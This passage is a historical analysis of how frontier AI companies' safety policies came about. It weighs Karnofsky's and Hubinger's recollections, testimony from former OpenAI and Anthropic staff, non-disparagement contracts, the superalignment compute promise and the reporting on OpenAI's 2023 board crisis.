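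In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to stop if tests give certain results. None of these comments is about a promise to stop, so they do not show that OpenAI had a scaling policy in mind in 2022.

OpenAI's policy writers explained their choice of name in the company's update for the UK summit, according to a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Karnofsky's 2023 essay. OpenAI wrote that it preferred "Risk-Informed Development Policy" to "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can increase dramatically "without significant increase in scale", for example through better algorithms. If the reader quoted accurately, someone later changed the name in the update, which would explain why the archived copy has "Preparedness Framework" instead. OpenAI's staff also knew about RSPs by late October, some seven weeks before they published their own policy, and had already decided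 how to distinguish it from an RSP.

Aleksander Mądry is an obvious firsthand source for the rest of the Preparedness Framework's history, and DeepMind's four repeat authors are obvious sources for the history of the Frontier Safety Framework.

### Karnofsky's memory against the 2023 texts

Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that METR's first post had captured the goals "pretty well", so it is fair to compare the two.

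Karnofsky's second goal closely matches METR's description of voluntary RSPs as a "testbed" for later regulation. Karnofsky used the same word in 2026. ARC Evals had used it before the edit of 26 October 2023, so the group did not add it to satisfy critics.

The first goal is also in the 2023 post, but there a company that failed would have to stop scaling, whereas in Karnofsky's later version it would be embarrassed. METR explained that an RSP commits a developer to succeed at its protective measures *if it wants to keep scaling*.

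The third goal changed more. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky hoped for "wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good". By 2026 he described a hoped-for consensus about risks and possible safeguards, and no longer mentioned pausing.

His claim that a voluntary pause was not a core goal is mostly right about his own aims. In the 2023 essay he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would adopt a pause backed by regulation. He liked RSPs partly because people who disagreed about the dangers could all support a conditional pause, which would make good regulation easier to get, but he said RSPs alone were not enough. His emphasis on regulation was therefore already present in 2023.

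But a pause was part of how the policies were meant to work. METR listed readiness to pause as an element of a good RSP. It expected companies that followed such policies to "halt AI development" when they found dangerous capabilities, provided the tests were accurate enough. For the most extreme capabilities, it suggested that a company might even commit to an indefinite pause. Readers of these documents were therefore right to expect a pause under the stated conditions, even if Karnofsky is correct that nobody was aiming for one.

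He relies heavily on METR's escape clause, which let a cautious company keep going if reckless ones would otherwise overtake it. The clause was in METR's text by 26 October 2023 at the latest, and Karnofsky quoted it at length in 2026 instead of trusting his memory. It came with demanding conditions, though, and the conditions got looser in later documents:

| Date | Document | When a company could go ahead without the required safeguards |
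|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's RSP, version 1.0 | Only in an extreme emergency |
| By October 2023 | METR's post on RSPs | Other developers pose unacceptable risks and every other way of preventing them has failed; the company tells its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe |
| September 2024 | Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment | A developer that ignores such commitments is close to building more capable models |
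| October 2024 | Anthropic's RSP, version 2.0 | A competitor has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections |
| February 2026 | Karnofsky's essay on version 3.0 | Companies should not commit to pausing alone in the first place |

Karnofsky wrote in the 2026 essay that getting responsible companies to slow down on their own was not part of the model of RSPs "as I see (and have seen) it". METR's clause, a last-resort exception, only partly supports him, because a company needs such an exception only if it would otherwise have to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Karnofsky conceded that he would now tone the clause down, and that it was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger.

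Karnofsky also wrote that he had always thought of the original RSP as a "v1" that Anthropic would revise. He had endorsed the "V1" view more than a year before version 3.0, when he replied to a critic under his 2023 essay. The critic had complained that supporters excused weak policies by calling them the V1 and promising to "raise ambition over time". In that exchange, revising a policy meant making it more ambitious, but in 2026 Karnofsky used the same idea to defend removing commitments.

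### The dispute over whether the policy was binding

Karnofsky acknowledged in 2026 that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". This concession is valuable because he was defending the company.

Some readers thought Karnofsky had not conceded enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum where the essay appeared, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP did bind the company to the mast. He had been questioning them about what he took to be an older promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many of them disputed that Anthropic had broken any such promise, but told him that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Habryka did not accuse Karnofsky himself of making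 such claims, and found his statements consistent over the years.

Karnofsky told another critic that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what. He wrote that he could not recall coming across such promises firsthand, and that he had mostly seen people cite one remark by Hubinger.

That remark dates from the 2023 discussion of *We're Not Ready*. A critic complained that Anthropic's policy was unclear about when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and accused the critic of not having read the document. He later added that Anthropic "has already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances". Another participant objected that the near-term conditions were mostly a checklist of security measures, which Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. Someone else thought there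 was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force a pause, and a reader set up a prediction market on the question. People with opposing views of the policy treated a pause by Anthropic alone as a real possibility.

In 2026 Hubinger objected to how people were using his words. He wrote that he had been arguing about whether the policy stated its conditions clearly, not whether Anthropic might change them. He also maintained that he had always been "extremely clear" that RSPs depended on governments turning them into regulation.

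In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger did urge readers to get governments to adopt RSP-like rules with the strictest conditions possible. But he made the point less clearly than he remembered. At the start of 2025, over a year before this dispute, a sympathetic commenter wished that he had more strongly emphasized regulation as "a key part of the picture".

Anthropic staff also presented the policy differently to different audiences. On a podcast of 6 October 2023, quoted in the comments on Hubinger's post, Amodei contrasted the RSP with two extremes, building as fast as possible and stopping altogether, and said the second "doesn't make much sense to me either". Hubinger, meanwhile, was telling people who wanted a pause that RSPs were the right way to get one. The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who had heard only Hubinger's would be more surprised by what happened in 2026.

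Documents can settle several parts of the dispute. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) explicitly promised to pause, but the promise lasted only as long as Anthropic's board chose to keep it. Someone who helped draft the policy publicly defended it as a commitment. The designers linked RSPs to regulation from the start.

The documents also show that outsiders had reason to read these policies as firm promises. ARC Evals originally wrote that adopting an RSP should be a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify when it's too dangerous" to continue, and react appropriately. The October 2023 edit made it a signal only of the developer's "likelihood" of doing so and added the word "ideally".

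Habryka gave no names, dates or transcripts for what employees told him, and it is unclear whether they were speaking for Anthropic or giving their own hopes, and whether executives knew. The *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a recording of the founders that the company published, makes his account more believable. In it, Tom Brown called the RSP "the holy document for Anthropic", and Chris Olah said that without progress on safety "we're gonna block". People who talk this way in a published recording probably talk at least as strongly in private. Still, Amodei and Olah were mostly describing how the policy would delay teams inside the company, and neither said that Anthropic would pause while competitors went ahead. Messages from the time, or independent recollections from others who were present, would be better evidence than either side has offered.

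### Hindsight bias

Both sides in this dispute know what eventually happened, and that knowledge distorts memory. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias.

In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students the same passage about fighting between British and Gurkha forces in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened. Those who were not told the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, compared with about 57% among those told that the British won. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were about 21% and 38%. In related experiments, people also remembered their own earlier predictions as closer to the actual outcome than they had been.

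By February 2026, Karnofsky knew that strong AI regulation had not arrived, and he had concluded that no leading company would pause by itself for long. Someone in that position is likely to remember having had low hopes for a voluntary pause, whether or not he did. His 2023 essay is therefore better evidence of his earlier hopes than his 2026 essay, though the later one is more detailed.

The critics face the same problem. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, posted that he had never believed in the RSP at all and asked readers to note that he had been right to call it empty. One reader searched for an earlier public statement in which he had done so and found none. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky had made such predictions at a 2024 conference, in a conversation with Anthropic staff and with perhaps thirty people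 in the room. The reader agreed that those people should give him credit, but said that ten witnesses to a conversation two years earlier typically remember ten slightly different versions.

Hindsight makes people feel that they saw things coming, so historians can put more trust in reports of surprise, which are probably accurate. Karnofsky wrote that he had hoped for a different political outcome, and that he had not expected people to treat RSPs as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise. Kaplan found the policy "much harder and more complicated than I anticipated" to put into practice. In 2026 Barnes wrote that METR's strategy had been fairly constant, but cautioned that her memory was "not great" and that she might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

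### Insiders, outsiders and people who were both

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. He disclosed the marriage at the top of *We're Not Ready*, along with a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. At the time he worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and he had earlier served on OpenAI's board. He began spending much of his time advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its RSP, and joined full-time in January 2025.

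When he was helping METR develop and pitch RSPs in 2023, he did not work for any of the companies he hoped would adopt them, but his household stood to gain if two of them did well. METR's acknowledgement of his help could be evidence that outsiders shaped Anthropic's policy, or that people close to Anthropic's leadership shaped METR's proposal. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether his wife or brother-in-law influenced his ideas, or whether he influenced theirs.

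Karnofsky's financial interest probably matters little when he describes dates or who worked with whom. It matters more when he explains why a company should not have to pause while its competitors continue, since Anthropic's owners would benefit from that conclusion. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to comments on the *Anthropic leadership conversation*. That reduces what his family stands to gain, but people can want a company to succeed for reasons other than money. He may also be right, and he had been calling for escape clauses since before he joined Anthropic.

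The other supposed outsiders also had close ties to the companies. Christiano had worked with Amodei at OpenAI, where Barnes had also worked before she started ARC Evals. If Amodei remembers correctly, the RSP began as a conversation between a chief executive and a former colleague. It then moved to a nonprofit, partly because other companies would trust it more there, and Anthropic later presented its own policy as following the nonprofit's framework. With a history like that, it is more useful to ask who contributed each part than whether the idea came from inside or outside the company. On present evidence, Christiano did most of the design, Barnes's group helped with the testing method, and Karnofsky worked on framing and persuasion. The only evidence that Amodei shared in the original idea is his own account.

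These ties persist. Karnofsky said in 2026 that Anthropic was struggling to find impartial outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, because many of its employees have friends in the AI safety world and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviewing. Historians who want independent confirmation of Anthropic's story will have the same difficulty, because many of the people best placed to give it belong to this small circle.

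## Public testimony of former employees and board members

People who have left an AI company have less reason to defend its safety policy than the people who designed it. Since 2024, former OpenAI staff, a former OpenAI director and a researcher leaving Anthropic have criticized these companies in resignation posts, interviews, open letters and testimony to Congress. Nearly all of this testimony is about whether the companies kept their promises. The witnesses have said very little about who wrote a scaling policy or why a company adopted one.

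| Witness | Position | What they could have seen | Main subject of their public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people; left May 2024 | The team's requests for resources and the replies | Products taking priority over safety |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher at OpenAI, 2022 to April 2024 | Internal policy debates, release reviews | Loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders |
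| William Saunders | Safety researcher at OpenAI for three years; left February 2024 | Safety research, internal security | Weak testing and security |
| Miles Brundage | Led policy research at OpenAI, then advised on readiness for advanced AI; 2018 to October 2024 | Release decisions and policy work from 2019 on | Whether OpenAI and the world are ready |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI director, 2021 to November 2023 | What executives told the board | Whether the board heard the truth |
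| Jacob Coxon | Model-training researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic; left September 2026 | The pace and culture of model development | Companies racing each other |
| David Robinson | Led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team; left in 2026 | The drafting of the current Preparedness Framework | Safety culture |

None of the seven worked at Anthropic when it adopted its RSP, or at Google DeepMind when it published its framework. Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies when he resigned, so he joined OpenAI around the time Anthropic published its policy. Any firsthand knowledge these witnesses have of how a scaling policy began is therefore about OpenAI's.

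### The few statements about origins

Robinson was the closest to the drafting. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on his resignation, he led the writing of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. OpenAI had thanked only unnamed "internal teams" for the April 2025 update, so his departure gave historians a named person to research. He was at the company for three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he arrived in about the spring of 2023, before OpenAI wrote the framework's first version. It is unclear whether he worked on that version.

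When he resigned, Robinson argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. The passages quoted in the press don't mention who proposed OpenAI's framework or what colleagues objected to. But "trial and error" is close to an unfriendly name for iterative deployment, which OpenAI cited in 2023 as the experience behind its framework. Robinson and OpenAI seem to agree about where the company's approach came from and to disagree about whether it is still good enough.

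In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its safety thinking that attributed its cautious release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to an outlook it had since abandoned. Brundage, who had worked on that release, publicly objected. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, sharing what it learned at each one, and that this foreshadowed iterative deployment. If he is right, part of the Preparedness Framework grew out of work done at OpenAI four years earlier. He was defending his own work, but the staged releases are a matter of public record. They are a precedent for rules about releasing models, but not for a promise to stop developing them.

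In June 2024, Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. Kokotajlo offered the story as evidence that companies ignore their own rules, but it also means the approval rule must have existed in 2022, when ChatGPT was at most a month old. OpenAI therefore cannot have created the DSB in response to the public alarm of 2023. Microsoft's confirmation makes this some of the firmest evidence that any former employee has provided, because the company had nothing to gain by confirming the story.

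### What leavers report about compliance

Leike announced his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his statement that safety culture and processes had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He is a strong witness on how OpenAI treated his team, because he knew about that treatment himself. He is a weaker witness on the company's motives, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

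Saunders and Toner both testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Saunders said that OpenAI had pioneered some kinds of testing for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly prioritized releasing models over rigor. He also described long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so this testimony deserves more trust than a blog post. However, OpenAI had no lawyer there to cross-examine him, and the senators wanted to know what laws to pass. Questions about legislation seldom reveal who drafted a lab's internal policies.

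Toner had said in a podcast interview that May that Sam Altman had more than once given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She later repeated some of her criticism under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She was a director until the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, so she may have seen early plans for the Preparedness Framework. Her claim also gives historians a reason to treat the board's minutes with caution if they ever obtain them. Minutes record what executives told the directors, and if Toner is right, some of that information was inaccurate.

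In 2026 Coxon criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quoted his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. His criticism fits the view that competition weakens safety policies, but he arrived too late to say whether competition produced them.

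Critics often suspect that people who resign publicly have made their money first. After Robinson left, one social media user proposed that all such posts should disclose how much stock the writer held and had sold. Coxon, by contrast, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he gave up money to leave. That is evidence of his sincerity, but it doesn't change how much he could see as a researcher on model training.

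Two senior Anthropic employees supported him while still in their jobs, including Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft the first RSP. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These remarks were frank, but they were about the future and not about how the policy was drafted. The same article quotes a warning that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. If so, historians who rely on public statements will underestimate how much fear of catastrophe contributed to the policies.

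Open letters are less informative than individual statements. They show what the signatories were willing to endorse but not what each had witnessed, and they leave out whatever the signatories disagree about. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, called for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. Two years later, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

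Later compilations can make this body of testimony look larger than it is. *The OpenAI Files*, a collection by two watchdog groups, draws on legal complaints, social media posts, news reports and open letters. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that much of the information was already public. The collection is a convenient index, but citing both it and Leike's posts for the same complaint counts his testimony twice.

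### The promise of 20% of compute

One specific dispute about compliance concerns a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced the superalignment team and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly in the form of specialized chips. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, when it had about 25 members.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it had never received anything close to that share. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later told reporters that the real figure was between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. OpenAI disputes this account, most clearly the suggestion that it saved the better chips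 for profitable work, but its reported denial gives no alternative percentage.

The wording of the promise leaves OpenAI some room for a defense. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed three possibilities:

- 20% in each of the four years. At 1–2%, the team received a tenth of what OpenAI had promised, or less.
- 5% a year, adding up to 20%. The team received between a fifth and two-fifths of its due.
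- 1% or 2% a year for three years, and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth. OpenAI was on schedule when it disbanded the team.

The percentages may also have different bases. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but the 1–2% estimate is a share of the company's total compute, which was probably growing. If the total had doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the old total, which is far below 20% but close to 5%. Kahn's sources avoided this problem by comparing the team's share with what OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, though they gave no exact number.

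OpenAI's handling of compute requests counts against the third reading. Researchers could ask for extra chips between the quarterly budgets, and Kahn's sources said that executives routinely rejected the superalignment team's requests. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have told the team so. According to reporting published years later, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If this secondhand account is accurate, OpenAI had no such schedule.

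The witnesses disagreed about timing. Five told Kahn that access to compute got worse after Altman's firing and return in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to fire Altman and never came back to work. A sixth source said the trouble had been there from the start. If the five are right, the shortage may have resulted from the crisis, but the sixth source's account suggests that OpenAI never gave the promise much weight.

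The sources were anonymous and the team was small, so Kahn's six sources and the later four probably include some of the same people and shouldn't be counted as ten witnesses. They also shared an interest in the team getting more chips. Even so, the team very likely received far less than 20%, because nobody has publicly given a higher figure and OpenAI could easily have done so. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant, and only the company's quarterly allocations and any planning papers from July 2023 could settle that.

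In a rare statement about why a company made a safety commitment, Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". At least one doctoral student at Berkeley had taken leave to join OpenAI after Altman impressed them by talking of committing a billion dollars to the problem. Companies compete for safety researchers, and a public commitment helps recruit and keep them. The same motive could have helped produce the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI began planning a few months later, but no former employee has publicly said so.

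### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause that had no end date. Anyone who signed and then publicly criticized OpenAI, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, could lose their vested equity. OpenAI told employees that they would also lose it if they refused to sign.

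The ban on mentioning the clause affected the historical record most. Outsiders couldn't tell a contented former employee from one who had signed, and they couldn't know that the clause existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman responded that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Days later Vox published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. He may have signed without reading closely. The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, so never having done so is a weak defense.

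On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the agreement had also bound the company not to criticize them. It did not release them from confidentiality. A former employee could then call the Preparedness Framework weak, but could not publish a draft of it or describe a confidential meeting about it. This may partly explain why former employees talk so much about culture and priorities, which they can discuss without revealing documents, and so little about drafting.

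Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it and to raise safety concerns. In version 2.0 of the RSP, released that October, Anthropic promised not to use such clauses in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Version 1.0 did not include this provision. The scandal at OpenAI probably contributed to its addition, which would make it one of the few parts of a scaling policy that former employees can claim to have caused.

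California's SB 53 now protects some whistleblowers. It bars large AI developers from punishing or gagging employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a model trainer like Coxon might not qualify. It also gives no right to talk to a journalist or a historian. From 2027, the state's attorney general is due to publish a yearly summary of the reports, without names.

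Companies can still dismiss people for mishandling information. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, 凤凰网 reported. Joshua Achiam, who had recently left his post as the company's chief futurist, replied that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal and that OpenAI had not said enough. Employees who saw this may be more reluctant to keep notes or copies of drafts, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

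### Who speaks and who stays silent

Public witnesses don't represent everyone who left, partly because some people fear losing money if they speak and partly because people with a complaint have more reason to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people leave a company and 20 of them are critical of its safety work. If each critic has a 50% chance of speaking publicly and everyone else has a 5% chance, we would expect 14 people to speak, 10 of them critics. If contracts cut the critics' chance to 10%, we would expect 6 people to speak, 2 of them critics.

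| Illustration | No contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Critics who speak (of 20) | 10 | 2 |
| Others who speak (of 80) | 4 | 4 |
| Critics' share of public voices | 10 of 14 (71%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Critics' share of all leavers | 20% | 20% |

Non-disparagement contracts can make a mostly hostile workforce look mostly satisfied. If a company drops them, the number of public critics might rise from two to ten, for example, even though nobody has changed their mind. This could explain some of the criticism of OpenAI after May 2024, so the increase is poor evidence that the company was getting worse.

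A historian who knew how much more often critics speak publicly than others could divide the odds of critics to others among public voices by that ratio. Without contracts, the odds are 10 to 4 and critics speak ten times as often, so the corrected odds are 1 to 4, or 20 critics in 100. With contracts, the odds are 2 to 4 and critics speak twice as often, which gives the same result. Nobody knows the real rates, but a historian could start by listing everyone who left and checking how many have spoken publicly.

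Departures alone are not a substitute for testimony, because people also leave for better jobs or because of a reorganization. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of advanced AI had left by that August, and Gizmodo has published a list of safety leaders who left the company. These people also don't decide independently. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who later testified in Musk's lawsuit, told colleagues in her resignation message that she was leaving partly because Brundage had left and OpenAI had dissolved his team, according to Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that Brundage thought OpenAI was not ready for the AI it was trying to build, but that he thought the same of the rest of the world.

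The worst gap for this history is the lack of testimony from people who helped write a policy and were content with the result. Suppose that five of the 100 former employees in the illustration helped write the policy and none were critical of it. If each has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Aleksander Mądry ran OpenAI's Preparedness team when the company published its Preparedness Framework, then moved to another job there. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work, until he stepped down too. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* called Mądry's move quiet and dated the team to December 2023, though OpenAI had announced it in October. Mądry could correct that date from memory and could probably say who wrote the framework's first draft, but he has not published an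 account of how the framework came about.

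## Press reporting on the OpenAI board crisis

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, its only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Journalists have since tried to find out what the directors meant. Several of the complaints were about safety reviews, so reporters had to learn who approved OpenAI's models, what Altman told the board about those approvals, and whether it was true. Most of what outsiders know about safety decisions inside OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 came out through this reporting on his firing.

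### How reporters built the main accounts

Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* published an excerpt from *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman, nearly 18 months after the firing. She drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* also came out in 2025. Hao interviewed more than 260 people for it, according to Big Think. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces long passages from her related article in *The Atlantic*, which draws on more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The book covers more than the firing. "This is not a corporate book," she writes in its opening pages, as quoted in RealClearBooks' *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025). In Scientific American's interview *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she compared AI companies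 to empires and called the pursuit of human-level AI "quasi-religious".

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the longest investigation of Sam Altman's firing in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. Over 18 months, they obtained internal messages and memos, interviewed more than 100 people with firsthand knowledge of how Altman does business, and interviewed Altman more than a dozen times. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow recalled that sources were very wary of being quoted at first, but many were speaking openly by the end. He also said he left some material out because Altman persuaded him it would be sensationalist.

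The two reporters disclosed that their magazine's owner has a deal letting OpenAI display its articles in search results, and that they are both parties to a lawsuit accusing Anthropic of using their books without permission.

These interview counts can make accounts of the boardroom seem better sourced than they are. OpenAI had six directors when it fired Altman, and two of them, Altman and Greg Brockman, were targets of the move. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. A reporter can interview 100 people about Altman's character and still depend on two or three for what happened at a particular meeting.

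### The December 2022 meeting

The most useful episode for the history of safety policies took place about a year before the firing. Farrow and Marantz reported that at a board meeting in December 2022, Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved various features in the still unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks and another that deployed it as a personal assistant.

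As McCauley left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. This was evidently Microsoft's unapproved test, which Daniel Kokotajlo made public in 2024. Altman had not mentioned it during hours of briefing. Kokotajlo said the model was an early GPT-4, whereas Farrow and Marantz call it an early version of ChatGPT. The difference matters because only models above a certain capability threshold needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board.

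The account of the India release is well supported because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. The account of the unapproved features has weaker support. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt, shows that a year before the *New Yorker* article, she had reported a dispute about safety approvals in "winter 2022". Toner has said publicly that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, but she may be the source, directly or through colleagues, of all these accounts. Farrow and Marantz print no reply from Altman about the meeting, though they give his answers to many other allegations. He could have been mistaken about the approvals rather than lying. The panel's records would show what it had approved by that day, and the board's minutes might show what he told the directors.

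Even so, the episode shows that by the end of 2022 OpenAI had a panel that could approve some features of a model and not others. The directors apparently did not see the panel's decisions routinely, because Toner had to ask. A year later, in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave its board the power to reverse its leaders' decisions about safety. The December meeting is a plausible reason for that clause, but nobody has reported a connection.

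After GPT-4's release in 2023, Jan Leike e-mailed board members that the company had "been going off the rails on its mission". He wrote that its first priority was product and revenue, followed by AI capabilities, and then alignment and safety. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that they should be "increasing" their scrutiny. These e-mails are better evidence of what the directors were hearing than anyone's later memory, and they show that safety complaints had reached the board well before OpenAI announced its Preparedness team. A dispute also arose that year over whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval at all.

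### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and several colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They focused on "costly signals", statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it doesn't follow through. One kind is "tying hands", which means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Their examples included public commitments to test AI models, and a scaling policy also closely fits the definition.

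In a case study, Toner and her co-authors compared two AI companies' attempts to signal a commitment to safety. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how it had been tested. Researchers liked it, but Toner and her co-authors thought the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had rushed to catch up, and Google had created a fast-track "green lane" through its internal reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. They presented this as a credible signal, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid adding to the "frantic corner-cutting".

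In an e-mail to colleagues seen by The New York Times, Altman complained that Toner's paper seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's (*Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, 2023). He also argued that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Futurism's summary of the article. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased some things better, and explained that she had been writing for academics.

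Altman then tried to get her off the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes a December 2023 *New Yorker* article in which Charles Duhigg, citing a person familiar with the events, reported that Altman had played directors off against one another to force her out. *New report illuminates why OpenAI board said Altman "was not consistently candid"*, a news report on Duhigg's article, has a subheading on whether this was "manipulation" or merely "ham-fisted" maneuvering.

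The two companies also had an older source of resentment. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a passage of the *Times* article that cites three people familiar with the attempt as saying that the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had first asked the board to remove Altman. Praise for Anthropic from one of his own directors was therefore likely to upset him.

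The quarrel offers some support for the view that competition produced OpenAI's scaling policy. Altman minded an unfavorable comparison with Anthropic on safety within weeks of Anthropic publishing its RSP, around the time OpenAI was planning its own policy. But the comparison was about product releases, and Altman reportedly responded by going after the person who made it, which is not evidence that he wanted to match Anthropic's rules.

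### Four explanations for the firing

The directors attributed Altman's firing to his dishonesty. The headline of Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes Toner's complaint that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Sutskever had sent other directors memos alleging a pattern of lying. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that his real fault, especially early in his career, was being "too much of a conflict avoider". People on a tense call after the firing remembered him saying "I can't change my personality" when the board pressed him about deception. He does not recall saying it, and suggested he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force.

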